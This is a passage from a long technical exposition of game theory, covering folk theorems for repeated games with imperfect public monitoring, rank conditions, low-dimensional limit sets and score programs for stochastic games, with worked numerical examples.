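When only one player has a nonzero weight, the other players' payments can't offset hers, so in the direction that maximises player i's payoff, her payments can't be positive. She doesn't need any, because she is already playing a best response in the profile that gives her the highest payoff. The other players' payments are unrestricted because they have no weight, and individual full rank is enough to ensure that payments exist that motivate them. The score is therefore player i's highest payoff in the stage game.

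In the opposite direction, the goal is to minimise her payoff, and her payments can't be negative. At a minmax profile she again plays a best response, so she needs no payments. The others may have to give up payoffs to punish her, or randomise between actions they don't like equally, but Step 3 ensures that suitable payments can make them willing to do so.

With two players, step 3 follows from pairwise full rank at every pure profile. The punished player has a pure best response, and only her action affects the other player's matrix. With three or more players, one punisher's randomising can hide what another does. Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose heads or tails, and player 3 wins 1 if she correctly names the choice of one of them, whichever she prefers to guess. To hold her to her minmax payoff of 1/2, players 1 and 2 must each choose heads half the time. Everyone sees a noisy report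 on player 3's guess and a separate signal with these probabilities:

| Players 1 and 2 choose | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Heads, tails | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Tails, heads | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Tails, tails | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Every pure profile has pairwise full rank. But if player 2 tosses a fair coin, the signal probabilities are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3 whichever side player 1 chooses. If player 1 gains 1 by choosing heads, no payments can make him randomise, and step 3 fails.

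Despite this failure, sufficiently patient players can bring player 3's payoff as close to 1/2 as they like. If player 2 chooses heads with probability 0.51, player 1's choice of tails raises the probability of y₃ by 0.002 and lowers that of y₁ by the same amount. Rewarding player 1 with 500 more after y₃ than after y₁ makes him indifferent, and player 3 gets at most 0.51. The required difference in rewards grows as player 2's probability of heads approaches 1/2, but it is finite for any probability above 1/2.

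### Giving each partner a separate report

Now let the partners keep their payoffs but see the two independent reports used earlier, each good with probability 0.9 if that partner works and 0.6 if not. There are four possible signals, and at the profile where both work the pair's matrix has three different rows:

| | Both good | Only 1's good | Only 2's good | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both work** | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
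| **Partner 1 shirks** | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| **Partner 2 shirks** | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

None of these rows is a combination of the other two, so the rank is 3 and the profile passes. The same is true at the other three pure profiles, so all four pass, including the minmax profile, in which both shirk. M therefore grows from 57% of the area of the feasible and individually rational set to all of it.

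A partner whose report is bad transfers 10/3 to the other. Shirking raises the probability of making this transfer from 0.1 to 0.4, which lowers the shirker's expected payoff by 0.3 × 10/3 = 1 and cancels the gain from shirking. Neither partner can affect the transfer he or she receives. When both work, each gives and receives 1/3 on average, so both keep their payoff of 2.

The same idea works in other directions. With weights (2, 1), partner 2 receives 20/3 when partner 1 pays 10/3, and partner 1 receives 5/3 when partner 2 pays 10/3, so the weighted payments sum to zero after every signal.

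If the partners can also make visible money payments, they can reach (2, 2) exactly. In Wolitzky's strategies, they work and pay what they owe until someone refuses to pay, and then they shirk forever. A partner who refuses saves (1 − δ) × 10/3 now but loses 2δ later, so the partners are willing to pay whenever δ is at least 5/8. Without money, they compensate each other through future play, for example when the partner who owes works while the other shirks. The outcome is then only approximately efficient, but the loss vanishes as δ approaches 1.

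Naghizadeh and Liu apply the test to any number of firms that have agreed to share information about security breaches. Each firm would rather conceal its own breaches, but all are better off if everyone discloses. An outside monitor publicly rates each firm as honest or not, with independent errors. They show that the minmax profile, in which every firm conceals, has individual full rank, and that the pure profiles have pairwise full rank. With two firms and equal weights, the payments have the same form as the partners'. A firm with a bad rating pays one with a good rating, and nobody pays if the ratings agree.

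### Threatening with a Nash equilibrium

The theorem above allows punishments down to the minmax payoff. A weaker version, the Nash-threat folk theorem, covers only payoffs that give every player more than some stage-game Nash equilibrium does. It doesn't need step 3, because the players can lower player i's payoff by playing that equilibrium, which needs no payments.

In the partnership the two versions coincide, because shirking is both the Nash equilibrium and the worst punishment. They differ when firms compete in quantities. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16. A firm can hold its rival's profit to zero by producing 12. The Nash-threat version covers only divisions of the monopoly profit of 36 that give each firm more than 16. The minmax version covers any division that gives both a positive profit,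 but each firm must then be willing to punish its rival by producing 12 units and selling them at a price of zero.

Wolitzky's Nash-threat version assumes pairwise full rank only at Pareto-efficient profiles, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. The transfer argument then guarantees only weighted averages of the Nash payoffs and the payoffs of efficient profiles, which may not include every feasible payoff vector that improves on the Nash equilibrium. Checking all the corners, as in step 2, avoids this problem.

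### When a signal never identifies the culprit

A game can fail at the profile that matters most and still satisfy the folk theorem. Go back to a single joint signal for the partners, but divide bad results into mediocre and terrible ones:

| Partners working | Good | Mediocre | Terrible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| One | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

If both partners are supposed to work, a deviation by either leaves only one working. Both deviations produce the same distribution of results, so the rank is 2 and the profile fails the rank condition. The least wasteful way to motivate both to work with certainty is to destroy a total of 25 after a terrible result, which lowers their combined payoff by 0.5 on average, to 3.5.

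If only partner 2 is supposed to work, a deviation by partner 1 leaves two working and a deviation by partner 2 leaves none. The matrix then contains all three rows of the table and has rank 3. Because this profile passes, almost all profiles close to mutual work pass too. The rank is full when a certain determinant isn't zero, and this determinant is a polynomial in the probabilities with which the partners work, so if it is nonzero somewhere, it is nonzero almost everywhere. The central condition in Fudenberg and colleagues' paper therefore requires only that suitable action profiles exist.

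Suppose partner 2 always works and partner 1 shirks a tenth of the time. If partner 2 shirks too, sometimes nobody works, which makes a terrible result much more likely. The partners can use this difference when they set payments. After a mediocre result, partner 1 pays partner 2 about 26.5. Partner 2 pays partner 1 about 64.4 after a terrible result and about 1.04 after a good one. These payments solve the equations above for weights (1, 1). Partner 1 gets 2.1 whether he works or shirks, and partner 2 gets 1.7 either way, for a total of 3.8. As partner 1 shirks less often, the total approaches 4 and the payments grow.

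A cartel whose price depends only on total output has the same structure. When two firms produce equal amounts, no one can tell from the price which of them raised its output, however many price levels there are. But suppose each firm can produce from zero to K units, and one produces zero while the other produces K. Any deviation by the first firm raises the total, and any deviation by the second lowers it. If the price distributions for the different totals are linearly independent, this profile passes the test. Patient firms then need not suffer the inefficiency of a price war that hurts both equally.

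### Actions that look alike

Individual full rank fails if a player has two actions with the same effect on signals. Suppose each partner can shirk by leaving early, which gains 1, or by idling at the office, which gains 0.5, and both have the same effect on the separate reports. Each partner's matrix has three rows but only rank 2. The pair's matrix would need rank 5 but has rank 3. The payment of 10/3 still deters both kinds of shirking.

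Pairwise identifiability covers such cases. It requires the rank of the pair's matrix to equal the sum of the ranks of the two players' own matrices, minus one. The condition holds here because 3 = 2 + 2 − 1. If a pure profile is enforceable and pairwise identifiable for every pair, transfers can enforce it in every direction that has at least two nonzero weights. Songzi Du found a mistake in the original proof of this result, and *Erratum*, by Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, gives a correct one.

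Their proof uses the dual of the problem of finding transfers. Transfers fail to exist only if the two players have some combination of deviations that is profitable on balance and whose effects on the signal probabilities cancel out. Under pairwise identifiability, each player's deviation in such a combination must also leave the signal probabilities unchanged on its own. No payments could deter a profitable deviation of that kind, so an enforceable profile has none, and the transfers exist.

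Every efficient profile is enforceable if each player's realised payoff depends only on her own action and the public signal. If a player could gain from a deviation that left the signal probabilities unchanged, the others' expected payoffs would stay the same, so the original profile would not have been efficient.

Product structure also implies pairwise identifiability, because each player's deviations change only her own part of the signal. Wolitzky notes that with a product structure and such realised payoffs, the Nash-threat theorem needs no rank conditions. The theorem could therefore hold even if a report on a partner were completely uninformative. If the partner could gain by shirking undetected at a profile, that profile would not be efficient.

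### After a failed test

Players may be able to sustain every individually rational payoff even if the test fails. The rank conditions use only the signal probabilities and guarantee transfers for any stage-game payoffs, but a particular game may need much weaker conditions. In the extreme case where every corner of the feasible set comes from a stage-game Nash equilibrium, players need no information to play those equilibria. The turn-taking games of van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2015) are a less extreme example.

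If a game fails the rank condition, the next steps are therefore to look for a nearby randomised profile that passes, try pairwise identifiability, and then compute the scores directly. To prove that the folk theorem fails, it is enough to find one direction λ in which the score k(λ) is below the highest weighted payoff in the feasible and individually rational set. For the partnership with one binary signal, (1, 1) is such a direction. The rank of 2 explains why this loss was possible, but proving it requires the score.

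Passing the rank test does not show how patient the players must be. If a separate report is good with probability 0.9 for a working partner and 0.89 for a shirking one, the rank is still 3, but the transfer has to rise from 10/3 to 100. At δ = 0.99, that requires a change in continuation payoffs of about 1.01 instead of 0.034. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) bounds the strength of incentives using the discount factor, the precision of monitoring and the variance of equilibrium payoffs. Group size also matters. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that, in games with independent noise for each player, cooperation is impossible if the signals can carry too little information per player relative to the discount rate.

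### Players who differ in patience

Sugaya proves that the same three conditions are sufficient when players have different discount factors that approach 1 with their relative patience fixed. Trading over time can then raise the players' total payoff. Suppose two players divide 1 between them in every period, each can secure only zero alone, and player 1 discounts the future twice as fast. If player 1 takes everything until half of player 2's total discount weight has passed, and player 2 takes everything afterward, only a quarter of player 1's weight remains at the switch. Player 1 therefore gets 3/4 and player 2 gets 1/2, although their stage-game payoffs never sum to more than 1.

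Such a plan must never push a player's continuation payoff below that player's minmax payoff, since the player would then do better by deviating. Sugaya proved that patient players can approximate every payoff vector that a plan meeting this condition can produce.

Full rank still works because it allows transfers between players at any rate. A change in player i's continuation payoff must now be weighted in proportion to her impatience as well as her weight in λ. This changes the rate of transfer between players but doesn't affect whether the equations have a solution. Directions that involve only one player don't change. Sugaya leaves open whether the folk theorem still holds with imperfect monitoring and unequal discounting when the stage game's feasible and individually rational set has too few dimensions.

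## When the limit set has too few dimensions

The theorem that PPE payoffs converge to M as players become patient assumes that M has an interior. If M is flat, like a line segment in a two-player game, it still contains every PPE payoff, but it may also contain payoffs that players can't sustain, however patient they are. *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* (Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi, 2007) solves this by repeating the calculation inside the smallest flat space that contains M.

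### How to notice a flat set

M contains only feasible payoffs, so it is flat whenever the feasible set is. This happens if two players always receive the same payoff, if all payoffs sum to a constant, or if one player is a mediator who always gets zero. An analyst can also flatten M by considering only equilibria in which players act alike. Weak signals can flatten M even if the feasible set has full dimension. For example, if the partners' signal were good with probability 0.9 whatever they did, M would be the single point (0, 0).

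The dimension of a computed set M is the rank of the vectors found by subtracting one of its corners from each of the others. It should equal the number of long-run players. If k(λ) + k(−λ) = 0 for some direction λ, M has no width in that direction. M can also be flat when no direction satisfies this equation, because several half-spaces may flatten it together. Cavounidis and colleagues state the interior condition when they apply the method, and Hörner and colleagues need it for their theorem on games with states.

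The proof of convergence fits a smooth set W inside M and requires W to contain the continuation payoffs, but a flat set may not contain them. Suppose M is a segment on which both players get the same payoff, and the program deters a deviation with a transfer from player 1 to player 2. The continuation payoffs then lie off the segment, and raising δ brings them closer to it but never onto it, so they are not equilibrium payoffs at any δ.

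### Repeating the calculation in a smaller space

The procedure works for any set A⁰ of action profiles. With no restriction, A⁰ contains every action profile. A flat space X is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and it need not pass through the origin. A vector is parallel to X if adding it to a point in X gives another point in X.

1. Let X be the space of all payoff vectors.
2. Solve the score program for every direction λ parallel to X. Use only profiles α in A⁰ whose payoffs u(α) lie in X, and only payments x(y) parallel to X. Let Q be the part of X that satisfies all the resulting inequalities.
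3. If Q is empty, stop, because no PPE uses only profiles in A⁰. If Q is a single point, stop and check whether it is the payoff of a stage-game Nash equilibrium in A⁰. If so, it is the answer, and otherwise there is again no such PPE.
4. If Q has the same dimension as X, stop. Q is the answer.
5. Otherwise, replace X with the smallest flat space that contains Q and return to step 2.

The extra restrictions never exclude an equilibrium. After each pass, all equilibrium payoffs lie in Q and therefore in the new X. Continuation payoffs are themselves equilibrium payoffs, so they also lie in X. Promise keeping then implies that today's payoffs u(α) lie in X.

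Each return to step 2 lowers the dimension of X by at least one, so a game with n long-run players needs at most n passes. An analyst can often save a pass by starting with a smaller flat space that contains the payoffs of every profile in A⁰.

The theorem is that the final set, Q*, contains, at every δ, the payoffs of every PPE that uses only profiles in A⁰. If Q* is not empty, the set of these payoffs converges to Q* as δ approaches 1, with or without a public random draw. With one change, the earlier proof works inside X, because Q* has an interior there and payments parallel to X keep continuation payoffs in X. The original proof produces payoffs inside W by having players play a stage-game Nash equilibrium today, but A⁰ may not contain one. Fudenberg and colleagues instead use any profile in A⁰ that can produce the target payoff with continuation payoffs in X. At a high enough δ, these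 continuation payoffs are close enough to the target to lie in W.

### A game in which everyone wants the same thing

The standard example comes from *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986). Three players each choose 0 or 1, and everyone sees the choices afterwards. Each player gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Any player's minmax payoff is 0, because the other two can choose different numbers.

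The first pass gives every vector (v, v, v) with v between 0 and 1. To see why it includes zero, consider the direction (−1, −1, −1), which corresponds to minimizing the total payoff. Suppose players 1 and 2 choose 0 and player 3 chooses 1. Player 3 could raise everyone's payoff to 1 by switching. In the program, this is deterred by a transfer: after a switch, player 3 loses 1 and each of the others gains half of that. The gains and losses sum to zero, so the profile's score is zero. But this transfer is impossible in the game, because the players always receive equal payoffs.

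For the second pass, X is the line v₁ = v₂ = v₃, so all three players must receive the same payment after each outcome. In the direction (−1, −1, −1), this payment can't be negative, so each player gets at least as much as any player could earn today by deviating.

Now consider the probabilities with which the players choose 0. At least two of the three are on the same side of 1/2, or equal to it. The remaining player can choose the action that those two favour, and all three then match with probability at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. No profile can push payoffs below 1/4, and if everyone tosses a fair coin they are exactly 1/4. The second pass therefore gives

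Q* = {(v, v, v) : 1/4 ≤ v ≤ 1}.

This set is one-dimensional, like X, so the procedure stops. The answer is easy to confirm, because 1/4 and 1 are both payoffs of stage-game Nash equilibria, and players can reach every payoff in between by switching between those equilibria. Players can't sustain any payoff below 1/4 at any discount factor, even though payoffs down to 0 are individually rational.

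### When players can see one another's actions

In this example, players can't punish one another without punishing themselves. A player will carry out a punishment that lowers her own payoff only if the others can treat her worse when she refuses. Fudenberg and Maskin ensure this by assuming full dimension, which lets players raise each punisher's payoff slightly afterwards without rewarding the original deviator. They don't need this assumption with two players and observed actions, because the players can hold each other to their minmax payoffs at the same time.

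The folk theorem does not need a full-dimensional payoff set. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, require only that no two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning that no player's payoff is a rescaled version of another's (u_j = c + d·u_i with d positive). Each player then has a feasible payoff vector that she likes less than the vectors used to punish the others. Three players whose payoffs always sum to zero have a feasible set with at most two dimensions, but they can still satisfy this condition. The condition is also necessary in games where no two players can be held to their lowest individually rational payoffs at once.

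If some players do have equivalent payoffs, Fudenberg and colleagues replace the minmax payoff with an effective minmax payoff. For player i, it is

min over α of [max of u_i(a_j, α₋ⱼ)],

where the maximum covers every action of each player j whose payoffs are equivalent to i's, including i herself. It also covers the actions that α_j uses with positive probability if player j's payoffs are exactly opposed to i's. In the matching game, the effective minmax payoff is 1/4.

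Wen's 1994 definition leaves out the opposed players because it assumes that everyone can see the probabilities with which others randomise. The following game shows the difference. Each number is the payoff of both player 1 and player 2, and player 3 gets its negative.

| | 3 chooses A, 2 left | 3 chooses A, 2 right | 3 chooses B, 2 left | 3 chooses B, 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 chooses up** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
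| **1 chooses down** | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Wen's value for player 1 is 5/2. It is reached when players 1 and 2 choose up and left and player 3 tosses a fair coin between A and B, because a deviation by player 1 or player 2 then gives them 5/2. But player 3 gets 0 from A and −4 from B, so she won't toss the coin unless later payoffs make up the difference. Rewarding her after B would lower player 1's payoff, which is already as low as possible. The only alternative is to punish her after A, which raises player 1's payoff to 4 whether player 3 chooses A or B. Player 1's payoff is lower if player 3 chooses A for certain, with player 1 choosing up and player 2 choosing left at least half the time. The highest payoff from a deviation is then 3, which is the effective minmax payoff.

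These values make the iteration unnecessary in games where actions are observed, all players are long-run, and no player is indifferent between all outcomes. If some feasible payoff vector gives every player more than their effective minmax payoff, the limit set consists of all feasible vectors that give every player at least that payoff. In the game above, players 1 and 2 can get anything from 3 to 4.

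### Equilibria in which players act alike

An equilibrium is strongly symmetric if all players use the same, possibly randomised, action after every public history. Players can still deviate in any way. Here A⁰ contains only the profiles in which all players use the same action, and in a symmetric game X is the line of equal payoffs.

The partners with separate reports can approach (2, 2) when a partner with a bad report compensates the other. If they must always act alike, a bad report can only lower both partners' payoffs. Punishing them only after two bad reports deters shirking with the smallest average loss. Two bad reports have probability 0.01 if both work and 0.04 if one shirks. Lowering each partner's payoff by 100/3 in that case deters shirking, because shirking raises the expected punishment by 0.03 × 100/3 = 1. When both work, the punishment lowers each partner's average payoff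 by 0.01 × 100/3 = 1/3, from 2 to 5/3.

No other punishment deters shirking with a smaller expected loss, because shirking makes no combination of reports more than four times as likely. If each partner works with probability x, the same bound gives a payoff of at most 3x − 4/3, which is highest at x = 1. The limit set is therefore the segment from (0, 0) to (5/3, 5/3). Symmetric partners can sustain the same payoffs with a single joint signal, so separate reports don't help partners who can't treat each other differently.

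*Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* attributes the lack of a folk theorem for strongly symmetric equilibria to the payoff lost in these group punishments. Better signals still reduce the loss by making punishments rarer. Suppose a scandal comes to light with probability 0.001 when both partners work and 0.01 when one shirks. If the partners punish only after a scandal, each loses only 0.001/0.009 = 1/9 and gets about 1.89. Patient partners can wait for such rare but informative events because they can make the punishment as large as necessary.

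The procedure also covers groups whose members act alike, such as buyers and sellers. With two groups, X has two dimensions, however many players there are. Fudenberg and colleagues note that computing the payoffs of such equilibria at a fixed δ can be impractical, but that the limit as δ approaches 1 is still fairly easy to find.

### Reaching the efficient frontier exactly

The folk theorem shows that patient players can get close to efficient payoffs, but it doesn't show whether they can reach them. To find out, one can take a flat face of the efficient frontier, such as an edge in a two-player game, and let A⁰ be the set of profiles whose payoffs lie on it. If Q* is not empty, players can exactly sustain every payoff in its interior relative to X when δ is high enough. All continuation payoffs are then also efficient, so the players can never all gain by agreeing to abandon the equilibrium.

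Suppose two players share a resource that is worth 1 to a player who uses it alone.

| | Player 2 uses it | Player 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 uses it** | 0.1, 0.1 (good: 0.6) | 1, 0 (good: 0.9) |
| **Player 1 waits** | 0, 1 (good: 0.9) | 0, 0 (good: 0.9) |

The efficient edge is v₁ + v₂ = 1, and players stay on it only if exactly one of them uses the resource in each period. Player 1's highest payoff on this edge is found from the case where he uses the resource and player 2 waits. Player 2 would gain 0.1 by intruding, but intruding lowers the probability of a good signal by 0.3, so she needs a reward of 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 after a good signal to keep waiting. This reward comes out of player 1's payoff with probability 0.9, so he gets at most 1 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.7.

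By symmetry, Q* is the segment from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.7). Checking the continuation payoffs directly shows that the whole segment is self-generating whenever δ is at least 8/11. The theorem alone gives no such bound on δ. Van der Schaar and colleagues criticize it for this, and their method for turn-taking games finds equilibria at specific discount factors. If intruding gained 0.2 instead of 0.1, player 1's payoff would have to be both at most 0.4 and at least 0.6, which is impossible, so no efficient PPE would exist.

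The partners with separate reports can't reach the frontier exactly either. On the edge from (2, 2) to (3, −1), partner 2 always works. If any PPE had payoffs on this edge, one of them would give partner 1 the least. Its continuation payoffs would lie on the same edge and couldn't give him less, so he could shirk today, get 3, and still get at least this lowest payoff later. His payoff would then have to be at least 3, which would leave partner 2 with −1, less than her minmax payoff of 0. The same argument applies to the other edge, so the partners can approach (2, 2) but never reach it.

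If the partners can instead see each other's actions, they can threaten to shirk forever after a deviation, which supports (2, 2) exactly at any δ of at least 1/3. The punishment is inefficient, but it never happens in equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues allow for such threats by requiring efficient play only after histories that can occur in equilibrium, and by dropping the incentive conditions for deviations that might produce a signal that is impossible without a deviation. The efficient payoffs that meet the remaining conditions are sustainable if they also give every player more than some payoff vector in the unrestricted limit set. In Athey and Bagwell's 2001 duopoly model, for example, the firms report their costs and then set prices, and they return to the one-shot equilibrium after any combination of report and price that should never occur.

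## Computing the patient limit when there are states

In a stochastic game, today's actions can affect which stage game the players face tomorrow. Hörner and colleagues extended the score program to stochastic games in which everyone can see the current state. In their version, the players' weighted payoff may rise from one period to the next because the game has moved to a better state, but these gains must cancel out by the time the game returns to the state it left.

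### One payoff set for each state

Player i's expected payoff u_i(ω, a) now depends on the current state ω and the action profile a. As before, p(y, ω′|ω, a) is the joint probability of the signal y and the next state ω′, and each starting state has its own set of PPE payoff vectors, E_ω(δ).

Self-generation likewise uses one set W(ω) for each state. In symbols, a payoff vector v is decomposable in state ω if some incentive-compatible action profile α satisfies

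v = (1 − δ) u(ω, α) + δ Σ p(y, ω′|ω, α) w(y, ω′),

where each continuation vector w(y, ω′) belongs to the next state's set, W(ω′). The family of sets is self-generating if, in every state ω, each vector in W(ω) is decomposable. An analyst has to check all the states together, because the payoffs in one set depend on continuation payoffs from the others.

A one-player game shows how this works. A machine is either good or worn. When it is good, its owner earns 3, and it wears out with probability 1/2. When it is worn, she can run it, which earns 1 and leaves a 0.2 chance that routine servicing makes it good again. Or she can repair it, which earns nothing this period but guarantees that it is good next period.

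At δ = 0.9 she does best to repair it. Her payoffs then solve

v(good) = 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × [v(good) + v(worn)]/2 and v(worn) = 0.9 v(good),

so v(good) ≈ 2.07 and v(worn) ≈ 1.86. The sets {2.07} and {1.86}, one for each state, form a self-generating family. Neither set is self-generating alone.

### Why the repeated-game program fails

In the repeated-game program, the weighted payoff cannot rise, because continuation payoffs come from the same set as today's payoffs. With states, continuation payoffs come from the next state's set, which may extend further in direction λ than the current state's.

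The most the owner can get from a worn machine is 1.86, and her payoff rises to 2.07 when she repairs it. If we required the weighted payoff never to rise, the program would give at most 1 for a worn machine, the most such a machine can earn today.

To see what we can require instead, let v(ω) be a vector in E_ω(δ) with the highest weighted value, and let w(ω→ω′, y) be the continuation payoffs when the state moves from ω to ω′ and the signal is y. As before, we rescale the change in payoffs:

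x(ω→ω′, y) = δ [w(ω→ω′, y) − v(ω)] / (1 − δ).

These increments do the same job as the payments x(y) in a repeated game, but they also reflect the difference between the two states. Since w(ω→ω′, y) belongs to the next state's set, its weighted value is at most λ·v(ω′). Therefore

λ·x(ω→ω′, y) ≤ δ [λ·v(ω′) − λ·v(ω)] / (1 − δ).

The right-hand side depends on δ and is positive if the next state is better. For a move from worn to good, it is 1.86 at δ = 0.9 and 1.99 at δ = 0.99, and it approaches 2 as δ approaches 1. It stays bounded because the difference between the two states' payoffs shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ, so for patient players, moving to a better state is like receiving a one-time gain.

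### Adding up the increments around a cycle

We can remove δ by adding up these bounds around a cycle, a path such as 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 that ends where it began and visits no other state twice. Each λ·v(ω) on the path appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the right-hand sides sum to zero. The weighted increments around any cycle therefore sum to at most zero, whatever signals occur along the way. Staying in the same state counts as a one-step cycle.

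The vectors v(ω) still differ between states, but the program uses a single vector v. Let ω̄ be the state in which λ·v(ω) is lowest. For every state ω, we add v(ω̄) − v(ω) to all the increments for transitions out of ω. This doesn't affect anyone's incentives, because it adds the same amount after every signal and next state. It changes the payoff in every state to v(ω̄) and never raises the weighted increments, so the cycle constraints still hold.

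For a direction λ, the program chooses an action profile α_ω for each state, a payoff vector v and increments x to maximise λ·v subject to

- v_i = u_i(ω, α_ω) + Σ p(y, ω′|ω, α_ω) x_i(ω→ω′, y) for every player i and state ω,
- no player can raise the right-hand side by choosing a different action in any state,
- the weighted increments λ·x sum to at most zero around every cycle, for every choice of signals along it.

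As before, the score k(λ) is the highest value of λ·v, and the scores in all directions define M. With only one state, the only cycle is staying there, so the program is the same as Fudenberg and Levine's. Any short-run player must also play a static best response in every state.

If there are two states and no signals, the cycle constraints are

λ·x(1→1) ≤ 0,

λ·x(2→2) ≤ 0,

λ·x(1→2) + λ·x(2→1) ≤ 0.

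With signals, the first two inequalities must hold for every signal, and the third for every pair of signals, one for each move.

The number of cycles grows quickly. Three states have 8 cycles, four have 24, and ten have more than a million. There is a shorter way to write the same constraints, which follows from a lemma in Hörner and colleagues' paper. The increments satisfy every cycle constraint exactly when we can give each state a number h(ω) such that

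λ·x(ω→ω′, y) ≤ h(ω′) − h(ω) for every ω, ω′ and y.

These inequalities imply the cycle constraints, because the differences in h cancel around a cycle. Conversely, suppose the cycle constraints hold, and let h(ω) be the highest sum of weighted increments on any path that ends in ω, counting a path with no steps as zero. Then h(ω) is finite, because going around a cycle never raises the sum. Adding a step from ω to ω′ to a path that ends in ω gives a path that ends in ω′, so h(ω′) is at least h(ω) + λ·x(ω→ω′, y).

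For ten states, this replaces over a million cycles with 100 inequalities per signal. The program is still linear in v, x and h once the action profiles are fixed. Here h(ω) is the value of being in state ω, and the weighted payoff may rise by at most the difference in value between two states.

This form also gives a quick upper bound. Weighting the payoff conditions by λ and using the inequality for h, we get

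λ·v ≤ λ·u(ω, α_ω) + (expected h in the next state) − h(ω).

Now average over states, using the long-run share of periods μ(ω) that the game spends in each state when the players use α. In the long run, the average of h is the same this period and next, so the terms in h cancel:

λ·v ≤ Σ μ(ω) λ·u(ω, α_ω).

A Markov strategy's score therefore never exceeds its long-run average weighted payoff.

### Two players who take turns being generous

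The two-player example by Hörner and colleagues, mentioned earlier, has no signals, and each player acts only in his or her own state. The payoffs of players 1 and 2 are as follows.

| | State 1 (player 1 acts) | State 2 (player 2 acts) | Probability of staying in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.1 |
| **R** | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 0.9 |

Choosing R lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. It also makes the player more likely to remain in his own state, where he earns less. If both always choose L, each gets 1 in every period, and this is an equilibrium. To do better, they must reward each other for choosing R, but the only evidence of anyone's choice is whether the state changed.

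In direction (1, 1), the total payoff is 3 when the acting player chooses R and 2 when he chooses L. The score can therefore be at most 3, and we need to find increments that reach it. Suppose both players choose R and each gets 3/2. Let s and m be player 1's increments when the game stays in state 1 and when it moves to state 2. He gets nothing today in state 1, so

0.9s + 0.1m = 1.5.

If he chooses L instead, he gets 1 today but is more likely to move. He is willing to choose R if

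0.9s + 0.1m ≥ 1 + 0.1s + 0.9m, or s − m ≥ 1.25.

Using the smallest difference that works gives s = 1.625 and m = 0.375. Player 2 can provide these increments. She gets 3 today and gives up 1.5 on average, which leaves her with 3/2. In state 2, the players exchange roles:

| Transition | Player 1's increment | Player 2's increment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 1.625 | −1.625 |
| 1 → 2 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
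| 2 → 2 | −1.625 | 1.625 |
| 2 → 1 | −0.375 | 0.375 |

Every row sums to zero, so all three cycle constraints hold with equality and the score is 3. Player 1's increment is positive even if the game moves to state 2, because in state 1 he earns less than his average payoff and has to recover the difference later. His incentive to choose R comes only from the gap of 1.25 between his two increments.

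The score is still 3 as long as the probability of staying is higher after R than after L. *Recursive methods in Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Takahashi and colleagues, 2010) uses probabilities of 1/3 after L and 2/3 after R. With these probabilities, the gap between player 1's increments must be 3, and the increments become 2.5 for staying and −0.5 for moving. If the probabilities were equal, no increments could motivate anyone to choose R, and (1, 1) would be the only PPE payoff vector.

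In direction (1, 1), the two states are equally valuable, so no single transition raises the weighted payoff. They are no longer equally valuable in direction (1, 0), where only player 1's payoff counts. He does best if he chooses L in state 1 and player 2 chooses R in state 2. The game then spends 90% of the time in state 2, and his long-run average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8.

The program reaches 2.8 by giving player 1 an increment of 2 when the game moves to state 2, −2 when it moves back to state 1, and zero when the state does not change. He gets 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 in state 1 and 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.8 in state 2. Player 2's increments have no weight in this direction, so they can take whatever values make her choose R. If every increment had to be zero or negative, player 1's score would be only 1, and the program would wrongly exclude (3/2, 3/2).

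These two scores don't determine M. *Recursive methods in Stochastic Games* points out that a complete answer requires solving infinitely many linear programs, and that in practice one guesses the set and checks it. The program also doesn't produce simple strategies, and at the time Hörner and colleagues still did not know how to construct equilibrium strategies for the example.

### What the theorem guarantees

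Hörner and colleagues' theorem assumes that M has a nonempty interior and that the difference between the PPE payoff sets for any two starting states vanishes as δ approaches 1. Under these assumptions, each set E_ω(δ) converges to M as δ approaches 1.

If M has an interior but the starting state continues to matter, the intersection of the sets E_ω(δ) still converges to M. This intersection is the set of payoff vectors that players can sustain from every starting state, so M may leave out payoffs that they can sustain only from some states.

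At a fixed discount factor, M is a weaker bound than in a repeated game, where it contains every PPE payoff vector at every δ. The derivation of the cycle constraints shows only that

k(λ) ≥ min over ω of [max of λ·v over E_ω(δ)].

For example, the machine owner's patient limit is 2, but at δ = 0.9 she gets 2.07 if the machine starts out good and 1.86 if it starts out worn. Players may therefore be able to beat the score from one particular state, but no discount factor lets them beat it from every state.

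### Proving that patient players can reach M

M is not too large, even though the cycle constraints are weaker than the original bounds on single transitions. To show this, we again take a smooth convex set W in the interior of M and show that all its vectors are PPE payoffs when δ is high enough. The same W has to work for every starting state.

As before, let v be a boundary point of W, let λ be the outward direction there, and let v* be a solution of the program whose weighted value exceeds that of v by ε > 0. In a repeated game, this gap is enough to move every continuation payoff vector inside W after one period. In a stochastic game, however, a move to a better state can raise the weighted payoff above its starting level.

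Hörner and colleagues therefore look several periods ahead. The players use α_ω whenever the state is ω, for a block of n periods. If their current payoff vector is w and the increment is x, their next payoff vector is

w + (1 − δ)(w − v* + x)/δ.

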